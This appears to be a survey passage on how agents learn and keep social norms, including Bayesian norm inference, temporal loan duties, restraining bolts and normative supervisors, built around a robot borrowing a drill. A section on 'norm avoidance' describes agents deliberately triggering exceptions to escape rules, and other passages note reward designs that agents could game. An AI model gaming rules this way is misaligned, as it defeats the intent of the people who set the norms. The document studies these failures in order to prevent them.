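Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016) that earlier methods assumed people nearly always break a norm or nearly always keep it. One group of these methods, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, starts from reprimands. To find an obligation, a program separates the sequences of events that ended in a reprimand from those that did not, and looks for an event missing from the first group but present in similar sequences in the second. If "borrow, use, go home" leads to a reprimand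 and "borrow, use, return, go home" does not, the missing event is the return. If everyone in a workshop returned their tools, the program would have no reprimands to learn from.

Oren and Meneguzzi took the opposite approach in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), first presented at a workshop in 2013. Their program watches agents who comply, works out what plans they are following, and looks for states that they always reach or always avoid. The basic version cannot handle occasional violations. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, an extended version does so by counting them and applying a threshold. Cranefield and colleagues thought it needed too much memory for practical use.

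Their own method uses both kinds of evidence. It compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all:

O(norm | data) = O(norm) × P(data | norm) / P(data | no norm)

Here O stands for odds. Working with odds means that the program never has to consider every possible combination of norms.

The simulated agents travel through a network of places, and the norms restrict their routes. In the experiments, observers notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice. At each step, there is also a 1% chance that someone punishes an agent for an unrelated reason. At these rates, a sanction when an agent's action would break a candidate norm multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98. If no sanction follows, the odds fall by a factor of about 50.

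The other evidence is the route an agent chooses. Suppose Ben has four equally good ways to leave the workshop, and only one passes the hook where Ana keeps her drill. If 99% of people comply with norms, seeing him take that route multiplies the odds that there is a norm of going past the hook, rather than no norm, by nearly four. To calculate this, the observer has to know where Ben is going and which routes he could have taken.

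Cranefield and colleagues compared the methods in a network of 35 places where agents ignored the norms 30% of the time. After 20 observations, 67% of the plans an agent chose using the Bayesian method's norms complied with the real norms. The norms from the Bayesian method also allowed 85% of all compliant plans. The corresponding figures were 5% and 1% for the method based on reprimands, and zero for the method based on plans.

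Cranefield and colleagues attributed the gap to the other two methods inferring too many norms, which rules out acceptable plans. That explanation fits the plan-based method, which inferred about 25 norms, but not the reprimand-based method, which inferred about 16, slightly fewer than the Bayesian method's 18. The comparison also favours the Bayesian method because all the real norms came from its language, as its designers acknowledged.

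That language cannot express Ben's deadline. It can require an agent to visit a place at the next step or at some point before the journey ends, but not within four days.

### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied how norms could emerge in a group whose members can all see every sanction (*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*). In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries grow faster when one colour dominates, so the group does best if everyone plants the same colour. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant.

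An agent shows disapproval by zapping another agent with a beam. Not zapping an agent within range counts as approval. Each agent uses the whole group's record of approval and disapproval to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a scene. The agent receives a small reward for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't.

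Groups with this classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more in total even though they zapped each other about as often. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A group can therefore enforce a norm consistently even if another norm would suit everyone better.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped updating the classifier partway through training. When they let it keep learning, the group's earnings in their second game rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish the cause, but one possibility is that once sanctions have suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproved. A robot that learned only from scoldings could similarly forget the return norm in a workshop where everyone followed it. In another test, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents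 without a classifier but worse than agents that could see every sanction.

The classifier judged each case from a single image, which was enough because agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to inferring that a child with chocolate all over their face stole a cookie, without having seen the theft. A late borrower has no such mark, so the classifier would need a sign such as a red tag on overdue tools. In principle, it could use an agent's full history instead, but the experiments did not test this.

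### One set of norms for everyone

Tan Zhi-Xuan, the first author of the paper on the Yale ownership robot, had called for norms that bind other agents and extend over time. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, which Zhi-Xuan wrote with Ninell Oldenburg in 2024, combines both features. It uses a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents that act at the same time, each with its own rewards. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add a set of possible norms and give each agent beliefs about which of them hold.

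A norm in this model is a function that takes one agent's history and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has not. Because the same function applies to everyone's history, a norm can be both agent-general and temporal.

Each agent assumes that all the others follow the same norms most of the time. Tan and Ong had used a similar idea to model human judgement. The assumption lets a learner combine what it sees Ben, Carla and Dan do into evidence about a single rule, without having to work out what each person believes about the rules. But it may mislead the learner if people follow different norms or are still learning them.

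The model represents a prohibition as an action and a forbidden result, such as moving to a place that has apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit, written ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩. For example, if an agent is a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, the agent must clean it within 20 steps. With one step per day, the drill rule would be:

```
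Pre:  lent(A, O, X)
Post: returned(X, O, A)
τ:    4
```

Whenever A lends O to X, X must return it to A within four days, so a tool lent on day 1 is due by the end of day 5.

The paper's formal condition for a violation has a minor indexing error. Read literally, it counts an obligation as broken whenever its trigger was true τ steps ago, even if the agent has since reached the goal. The paper's examples make the intended meaning clear.

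Like the LTL formula that counts evenings, this rule fixes the length of the loan. A designer could instead use the trigger "X still has O, and the loan ends tomorrow" with a limit of one day. The trigger would then come later if Ana extended the loan, but the borrower would have no duty to plan for until the day before the deadline.

### How the agents plan

The agents in the model normally plan to collect as much reward as they can while avoiding prohibited acts, and they ignore any obligations that might arise later. When the condition that triggers an obligation becomes true, they switch to reaching the obligation's goal as efficiently as possible, still without breaking prohibitions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the same as eating an apple.

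An agent with several active obligations deals with them in the order they arose, which could make some loans overdue. Suppose that on Monday Ben borrows a ladder for two weeks, and on Tuesday he borrows a saw for one day. If he planned this way, he would return the ladder first, even if that made the saw late. Other planners for temporal duties handle deadlines more carefully.

An agent that is unsure which norms hold can follow every norm whose probability is above a threshold, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set at 0.95. Alternatively, it can draw a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follow them for a few steps, and then draw again. This sampling lets agents try out norms they are unsure of, but it causes problems for long tasks.

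### How the learner updates its beliefs

The learner assumes that the others know the norms and plan as described above. For each candidate norm ν, it works out how likely their actions would be if ν held, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) × P(ν)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of an action a is proportional to exp(Q(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value to an agent who follows ν. Agents therefore usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes.

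A learner of this kind can learn from every step someone takes towards a goal. Suppose Ben is carrying the drill, and the return norm makes a step towards Ana's hook worth 0.4 more than a step away from it. He then steps towards the hook with a probability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 if he has no reason to prefer either direction. One such step multiplies the odds that the norm holds by only 1.2, but five multiply the odds by about 2.5.

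Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). These can form about 3 × 10^20 different sets, far too many to compare. The learner therefore uses a mean-field approximation, which reduces the task to 68 small updates, one for each norm, as if that norm were the only one that could hold.

Each candidate norm starts at a probability of 0.05, so its odds have to rise by a factor of 361 to pass the threshold of 0.95. If each return triples the odds, as in the earlier example, a robot would need to see six returns in a row.

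### What the learner got right and wrong

In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps in a simulated world with apple fields and a river. The experienced agents were a farmer, a cleaner and an "egalitarian", and they followed five norms, including three obligations. The researchers ran each condition 13 times. In the table, recall is the share of the real norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real.

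| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The learner found about four of the five norms in 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from trial and reward need millions. It had the advantage of starting with a list of candidate norms and a model of how the world works. Its role was egalitarian, so some of the duties it learned, such as the cleaner's, would never apply to it. A workshop robot likewise has to learn other agents' duties, such as what borrowers owe.

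A precision of 0.32 implies that the learner also adopted roughly nine norms that nobody was following. One of the two causes Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identified was that some situations never arose. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden at such times. In the workshop, if Carla always swept up before the sawdust got deep, a robot might similarly conclude that nobody may drill in deep sawdust.

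The other cause was overlap between candidate rules. Cleaning the river when it is 30% dirty also supports a rule about cleaning it at 40%. Full Bayesian inference would leave one rule at a low probability if the other already accounted for the evidence. The mean-field approximation cannot do this because it updates each rule separately. Likewise, a return on day 3 would support time limits of two, three and four days together.

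Some of these mistakes are harmless. Anyone who must clean the river at 30% must also clean it at 40%, so adopting the second rule changes nothing. But a rule against moving could leave a robot standing still, and a two-day time limit would make it treat Ben as late on day 4.

The learner did worst on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving this norm an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, which often made the duty hard to fulfil, and the learner often treated the missing payments as evidence that no such norm existed. The farmer's steps towards the cleaner should have raised the norm's probability, but evidently they did not raise it enough. A better learner would have to estimate how hard each duty is to fulfil, as in the case of the locked workshop.

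When agents followed the norms, they collected more apples in total and fewer fields dried out than when no norms were in force. The cleaning duties helped more than the bans on picking apples where few were left.

### How a group loses a duty

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms would persist as agents died and newcomers replaced them. Each of the three roles had two agents, and three of the six agents knew the norms at the start. Each newcomer had the same role as the agent it replaced, but had to learn the norms from scratch.

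The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out, and even lives of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. This surprised the researchers, because learners in the first experiment had picked up most obligations within 300 steps.

One reason is that an agent can learn a prohibition by watching all five other agents, but a new cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Sampling probably made this worse. The agents drew a new set of norms every ten steps, and an agent abandoned any obligation it was working on if the new set left it out. If an agent gives a duty a probability of 0.7 and the duty must appear in three draws in a row to be completed, the agent will succeed only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The newcomer then sees the duty fulfilled less often and believes in it less, which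 makes it more likely to abandon the duty itself.

A robot could avoid this problem by committing to any duty it has started to fulfil. It would still be short of examples if few people in the workshop borrowed anything.

In a final experiment, three learners started with no established norms and no sanctions. They still came to agree on some norms by watching each other and trying out ones they were unsure of. Many of these norms were pointless, such as not moving while facing east, which emerged in about six of the 13 runs. The learners were built to avoid breaking any norm they believed in, so a pattern that arose by chance could become a rule just because everyone respected it.

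*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) cites this tendency to learn useless or irrational norms as a reason for caution in medicine. It adds an external check, called practice verification, to a similar Bayesian learner. In a workshop, the robot could check a suspected norm by asking Ana.

### Language models as newcomers

More recent studies have tested whether AI models can learn unfamiliar norms from a community. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a group of models that discuss difficult exam questions. The group follows a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." and withhold their reasoning. Friends often react similarly to a late borrower. Ana may say nothing to Ben about a late return, but find an excuse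 the next time he asks for a tool.

A record of the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when a version of Claude Sonnet wrote the newcomer's messages. The newcomer did much better when a separate module compared its drafts with the group's messages and edited them to fit.

The module also tended to copy individual members' quirks that had nothing to do with the norm, such as adding a particular symbol. The models that followed the real norm best generally copied the most quirks. Versions that took refusals into account copied them somewhat less.

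Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave group members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children become more selective when copying has drawbacks, but the models did not. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. A robot with the same weakness might see Dan always return tools wrapped in newspaper and conclude that borrowers must wrap them.

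*NormGym* includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had already mastered, but gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. This test was easier because *NormGym* identifies each violation with a red mark, while a refusal in the discussion group does not show what was wrong with the message.

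*NormGym* also gives some evidence about norms that depend on time. One kind of norm depends only on which place an agent enters, while another covers direction of travel, timing and earlier visits. On familiar layouts, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 69.4% of episodes with the first kind and 48.5% with the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 36.1% to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse with the second kind on familiar layouts, but better on new ones. It did worse with the second kind even when it knew the norm, so part of the difficulty is in following such norms after learning them.

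None of the norms in these two groups is a duty like Ben's, because an agent that stood still throughout would break none of them. Even the norm about visiting a certain zone before sitting down only restricts sitting, and doesn't require anyone to visit the zone or sit. A model could therefore master all these norms without having to work out why someone failed to act.

### Watching in a real workshop

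Learners in simulations such as *NormGym* and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game see every action, but a robot in a workshop misses some. This matters more for duties, because an unseen return looks like a failure to return the tool. Suppose the norm exists, people return tools on time 90% of the time, and the robot sees 60% of those returns. It then sees a return after 54% of loans. If it treats the other 46% as failures, it will on average become increasingly confident that there is no norm, because each apparent failure divides the odds of a norm by seven, while each return only triples them.

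The robot can correct for this if it knows how much it misses. Given the same figures, it should see no return after 46% of loans if the norm exists and after 82% if it doesn't, so a loan with no visible return should reduce the odds that the norm exists by a factor of only about 1.8. The robot can also look for traces of a return. If the drill is back on Ana's hook on the morning of day 6, someone has returned it, although the robot may not know who or when.

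The simulation also made roles easy to identify, because an agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner or a farmer. A robot couldn't tell that Ben is a borrower by looking at him. Learning was also easier because the candidate norms were built from a few known features of the world, but none of the norms specified who the other party had to be. The payment norms, for instance, only required an agent to "pay someone". A robot that learned such a rule for tools would treat Ben as having complied if he gave Ana's drill to Carla.

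Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the robot's starting beliefs, so for an ordinary loan the robot would not need to start from a probability of 0.05. Those beliefs would already include the rule that people are generally expected to return what they borrow. If the robot started at 0.95, one unexplained failure would lower its belief only to 0.73. Watching would then mainly help it learn local details, such as whether people in this workshop mind getting a tool back on Monday when the agreed day was Friday.

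## Planning and learning to keep a duty over time

Suppose the robot is now the borrower. Ana has lent it her drill to put up a shelf, and it must return the drill by the end of day 5. To follow this rule, the robot has to choose each day between drilling and taking the drill back, but the usual model for such choices, the Markov decision process, does not record when the loan began.

### The missing memory

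A policy for such a process assigns an action to each state. Suppose the state records only that the robot has the drill and that the shelf is half finished. If this is true on both day 2 and day 5, the policy gives the same action on both days. The robot either returns the drill on day 2 with the shelf unfinished, or keeps drilling on day 5. Choosing at random would not help, because the robot would be no more likely to return the drill on day 5 than on day 2.

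The loan monitor, with its countdown from "4 days left" to "overdue", supplies the missing memory. A designer can pair each workshop state s with a monitor state q and let the policy choose an action for each pair. The result is a product decision process:

P((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

Here L(s′) lists the propositions that are true in the new workshop state, and δ is the monitor's rule for changing its own state. The workshop changes as before, and the monitor updates its state in response. "Half-finished shelf, 4 days left" and "half-finished shelf, 1 day left" are now different states, so the robot can drill in one and go to Ana in the other.

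### Suspending a norm at a cost

A robot with several duties can't always keep them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let it break some of them temporarily. They write each norm as an LTL formula with a weight for its importance, turn each formula into an automaton, and combine the automata with the decision process. At every step the robot chooses an ordinary action and whether to "keep" or "suspend" each norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton reads the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight.

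The planner looks for behaviour that satisfies every formula on the steps it does not skip, at the lowest expected total cost. It multiplies a cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt people (5), not to damage itself (200) and not to let people get hurt (40,000). In one scenario, broken glass lay on the floor, and a person had a 0.125 chance of walking into that room at each step. Leaving the glass for one step carried an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up, although the damage to itself carried a penalty of 200.

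In another scenario the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone and had a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrived. Warning the person and then never cleaning up the glass would cost

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupted the call and permanently left the glass where it was. The result depends on the discount factor of 0.99, which makes the total penalty for never cleaning again only 100. With a factor of 0.999, that penalty would be 1,000, and vacuuming up the glass would have the lower penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

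The planner must also be given the probability of every result in advance, and the time and memory it uses grow exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, each ordinary action comes with 1,024 combinations of "keep" and "suspend".

### Finish the job or return the drill

Suppose the drill is due in 4 steps, the job takes another 3, and taking the drill back to Ana takes 2. If the robot finishes the job first, it returns the drill at step 5, one step late. Finishing is worth 4. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner puts norms ahead of ordinary rewards, so the 4 has to be the weight of a competing duty, such as a promise to put up Carla's shelf today. Ignoring the discount, the options compare as follows:

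| | Lateness costs 5 | Lateness costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Return the drill first | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the job first | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The robot returns the drill first if lateness costs 5 and finishes the job if it costs 3.

The penalty for returning the drill late also depends on when `due` is true in `¬due U returned`. If `due` is true only at step 4, the robot can suspend the norm at that step and incur a single penalty, whether it returns the drill at step 5 or at step 50. To penalize every late step, the designer has to keep `due` true from the deadline until the robot returns the drill.

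The table also omits asking Ana for more time. If asking reduces the value by 0.5, takes no time and has a 60% chance of success, it is worth at least 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.9, more than either row at either price. The planner can find this option only if the designer has included it among the robot's actions.

### Should a duty have a price?

Numerical penalties for breaking duties let a robot act sensibly when duties conflict, as with the broken glass. They also make lateness acceptable whenever the job is worth more than the penalty. If the penalty for lateness is 5, a job worth 6 justifies it, although Ana never agreed to those terms. In effect, the robot gives itself an extension that only Ana can grant, and she receives nothing in return because the penalty is only a number in the robot's calculation.

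The alternative is to treat the duty as a constraint and rule out any plan that breaks it. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube across a grid of nine cells without entering the centre cell, unless a sign permitted it. A program derived the arm's duties from rules written in defeasible deontic logic, in which some rules can override others. One version of the planner ignored these duties, another discarded every push that it predicted would break the ban, and a third treated each predicted violation as equal to losing half a cell's width of progress. The researchers ran each version 400 times.

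| Version | Reached the goal | Kept the ban on the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Rules as constraints | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Rules as prices | 95.8% | 44.8% |

The arm complied more with the constraint but finished more jobs with the penalty. Part of the difference in finished jobs comes from another rule. A violation could turn the sign red, which required the arm to stop moving. The version with constraints always obeyed this rule, while the version with penalties obeyed it only 37.9% of the time. Waldner and colleagues also tested only one penalty size, and a larger one might have narrowed the gap in compliance.

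Even the version with constraints broke the ban in about a third of its runs, mostly because it misjudged where the cube was or would end up. A version that used the simulator's exact positions complied with the rules 93% of the time. Leaving a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the ordinary version's compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. Errors also produced false duties. Of 129 orders to move the cube out of the centre, 68 were given when the cube was not there. Similarly, a borrowing robot that misread a date could buy Ana a new drill bit it did not owe her.

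The results also depended heavily on what counted as being "in" a cell. Rescoring the same runs using the cube's midpoint instead of its whole area raised compliance with the ban from 65.5% to 94.8%. A designer has to make a similar choice about "returned", which could mean in Ana's hands, on her hook or just inside her door.

In a further experiment, the researchers withdrew any permission for the cube to be in the centre at step 3. The cube was there in 152 of the 400 runs, usually with permission, and in 114 of these the arm had moved it out by the next step. Similarly, if Ana asks for her drill back early, the robot must return it even though it did nothing wrong by having it.

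### A minimum chance of compliance

No robot can be certain of returning a drill on time, so a strict constraint may rule out every plan. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead require a minimum probability of compliance. For the drill, the constraint could be

`P≥0.9(¬overdue U returned)`

which means that the robot has at least a 90% chance of returning the drill before it is overdue. The reward for the job remains separate, and no amount of it can buy a lower probability.

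Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint. At each state it finds the actions that keep the probability high enough, and switches to one of them if that increases the expected reward. It stops when no single change helps. They present a proof that the final policy satisfies the constraint and is a local optimum, which means that changing the action at any one state would not improve it.

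The proof has a gap that matters for loans. Suppose the state does not record the day, the constraint requires only that the drill comes back eventually, and the current policy is to return it immediately. The algorithm considers working today and following the current policy tomorrow. The drill would still certainly come back, so the change passes the check. But tomorrow's state is the same as today's, so under the new policy the robot works every day and never returns the drill. Recording the days left removes this loop. Small risks can still accumulate, since a 95% chance of reaching a state with a 90% chance of success gives only an 85.5% chance overall. Checking the whole policy again after each change would solve both problems.

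In the experiments, the algorithm found the best policy for a process with four states. With six states, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Trying random actions helped it move beyond such suboptimal policies, but when the constraint also required it to avoid a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

### Restraining bolts

A robot that learns by trial and reward does not know the probabilities that Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) designed an attachment for such robots in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, naming it after the device that restricts droids in Star Wars. The designer gives the bolt a list of temporal formulas, each with a reward. The bolt observes the world through its own sensors and runs an automaton for each formula. It sends the robot a reward whenever a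 formula is satisfied. It also sends the current state of each automaton, which the robot needs in order to act differently at different stages of the task.

The formulas can mention things that the robot cannot perceive. In one example, the bolt's formula requires a robot at a party to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot cannot recognise guests or remember who has had a drink, but the bolt has the sensors for this.

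In the video game Breakout, simulated players learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. A player that could shoot had five minutes to learn, and one that could only move its paddle had an hour. The researchers chose time limits long enough that the learner always found a policy that met the formulas, so the tests show that learning is possible but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

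De Giacomo and colleagues proved that learning with a bolt is equivalent to ordinary learning on a product process, so standard algorithms can find the best policy. That policy earns the highest total reward, but it may not be obedient. If finishing the shelf earns 4 and returning the drill on time earns 3, a robot that must choose between them will finish the shelf and return the drill late. The proof also assumes that information available only to the bolt would not help predict what happens next. This would be false if the bolt could detect whether Ana was at home and the robot could not.

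Rewarding compliance has another problem, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, avoid by penalising violations. A robot that has borrowed nothing complies with the return rule at every step. If it earned a reward each time, it could gain by dragging out its work. In their normative restraining bolts, each formula therefore describes a breach and carries a penalty:

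`F(lent ∧ (¬returned U (due ∧ ¬returned)))`

This is true if Ana lends the drill and it is still not back at the end of the due date. The researchers' general pattern for achievement obligations leaves out the final `¬returned`, so with this marker, a return on day 5 itself would count as late.

After a breach, the bolt must reset the automaton so it can detect the next one. For a maintenance obligation, such as keeping the drill indoors, the automaton goes back one state, and the penalty recurs for as long as the breach continues. For an achievement obligation, the automaton goes back to the start. A robot that misses the day 5 deadline would therefore receive one penalty and have no further incentive to return the drill, unless the designer added a duty to return overdue tools that starts again each day.

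### Ranking the norms

Designers of these bolts had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) let the designer rank the norms, and an algorithm calculates the penalties that enforce the ranking. The robot learns a separate value estimate for each norm and another for its job. If Ana gives the robot the drill, the designer can remove the penalty for keeping it and does not have to retrain the robot.

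The paper proves that if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once, one policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Where norms conflict, their ranking determines which takes priority. Violations can still occur under a policy that minimises them, and because of the discount, a breach next week counts for less than one today.

The algorithm is practical only for small problems. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combined normative restraining bolts with neural networks, and their agents learned to handle temporal obligations and conflicting norms in Pac-Man. The researchers could no longer calculate the penalties, so they searched for good ones by training agents with different penalty values.

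They also found that a strict ranking is risky where accidents are always possible. If "do not scratch the drill" ranks above "return the drill on time", the robot would leave the drill on the bench forever, because carrying it always risks a scratch. They therefore let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, which improved overall performance. In effect, this allows trade-offs between duties again, although doing the job better still cannot justify breaking a norm.

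### Normative supervisors

A normative supervisor checks the robot's possible actions before the robot acts. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a supervisor that receives the facts about the present state and a set of norms, including exceptions and definitions. For example, traffic law may forbid proceeding at a red light but permit a right turn if it is safe. A program can recognise the permission as an exception only if it also has the definition that turning right counts as proceeding. Similarly, Ana's workshop might define handing the drill to her sister as returning it.

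A theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes those actions from the robot's options. If no action complies, the supervisor recommends those that violate the norms least. If the facts are correct, the robot therefore never takes an action that the prover can show to be forbidden while a compliant one is available.

This guarantee covers only the present step. If the robot has one step left and Ana's house is two steps away, it will be late whatever it does, even though no norm forbade it to keep drilling a step earlier. Neufeld also used the supervisor during training, to punish forbidden actions instead of blocking them. A learner can then link a later punishment to the earlier choice that made it unavoidable, as long as its state includes the time left. In tests with Pac-Man, the agent learned compliance as a separate objective, and the method worked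 regardless of the size of the punishment.

### Arranging for a norm not to apply

Suppose the workshop lets borrowers keep a drill for one more night if its battery is flat, so that they can charge it. On the evening of day 5, the robot runs the drill in the air until the battery is flat. It keeps the drill overnight and finishes the shelf in the morning. No monitor reports a violation, because the exception applies.

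Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds.

The thesis calls a norm "defeated" when an exception has switched it off. An agent that then does what the norm would have forbidden is avoiding the norm unless it has one of two excuses:

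- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another goal by lawful means, and could not have reached that goal without defeating it.

Read literally, the definition requires both excuses, but in the thesis's examples, either is enough. An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. The robot is responsible for the flat battery because it could have switched the drill off, but it would not be responsible if the battery had failed in the cold.

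Alcaraz proposes three remedies, each of which ranks the agent's objectives. The simplest, Lex, first minimises violations, then minimises uses of exceptions that the agent created, and then maximises reward. Lex-C also prefers a fully compliant route to the goal if there is one, even when the exception arose by accident. Lex-O adds an allowance for the second excuse. Suppose the robot flattens the battery through genuine use while putting up a shelf for Carla on day 5. Lex and Lex-C would have it return the drill that evening anyway, while Lex-O would let it keep the drill overnight and finish its own shelf.

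On six test cases, a policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Each case is a tiny process with no chance events, built to represent one combination of conditions from the definition. The scores therefore show that the remedies match the definition, but not how well they would work in a real workshop. Lex-O's lead over Lex-C also depends on a judgement about a case like Carla's shelf, and Alcaraz suggests that anyone who disagrees with that judgement should use Lex-C.

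The test of responsibility could give the wrong result when people have normative powers. If the robot asks Ana for an extension, the day 5 deadline becomes more likely to stop applying. A designer who represented extensions as exceptions would therefore teach the robot not to ask, although a considerate borrower should ask. It would be better to treat an extension as a new norm that Ana has created.

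Several agents could also work together to avoid norms, a problem the thesis leaves open. For example, if Ben drains the robot's battery and the robot drains Ben's, each can blame an outside cause.

### When someone else is the borrower

None of these methods, as published, can represent a duty as Ben's rather than the robot's. Makarova and Abbas treat other agents as part of the environment, and Kasenberg and Scheutz leave settings with several agents to future work. A formula can mention Ben, but the robot receives the penalty. If a designer gave a restraining bolt the formula for Ben's late return, the robot would lose reward whenever Ben was late and might learn to take the drill off his bench on day 4.

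The supervisor comes closest, because its theorem prover could derive that Ben is in breach if the rules named the person they bind. The supervisor would still filter only the robot's actions, whereas the norm-augmented Markov game gives each agent its own duties.

The product process can still help the robot deal with Ben's loan. A designer can add Ben's monitor to the robot's state without attaching any penalty to it. The robot can then learn how often he returns tools on time, while the penalties apply only to its own duties, such as reminding him on the last day:

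`F(ben_one_day_left ∧ ¬reminded)`

With this formula, the robot pays if it forgets the reminder, and Ben's lateness costs it nothing.
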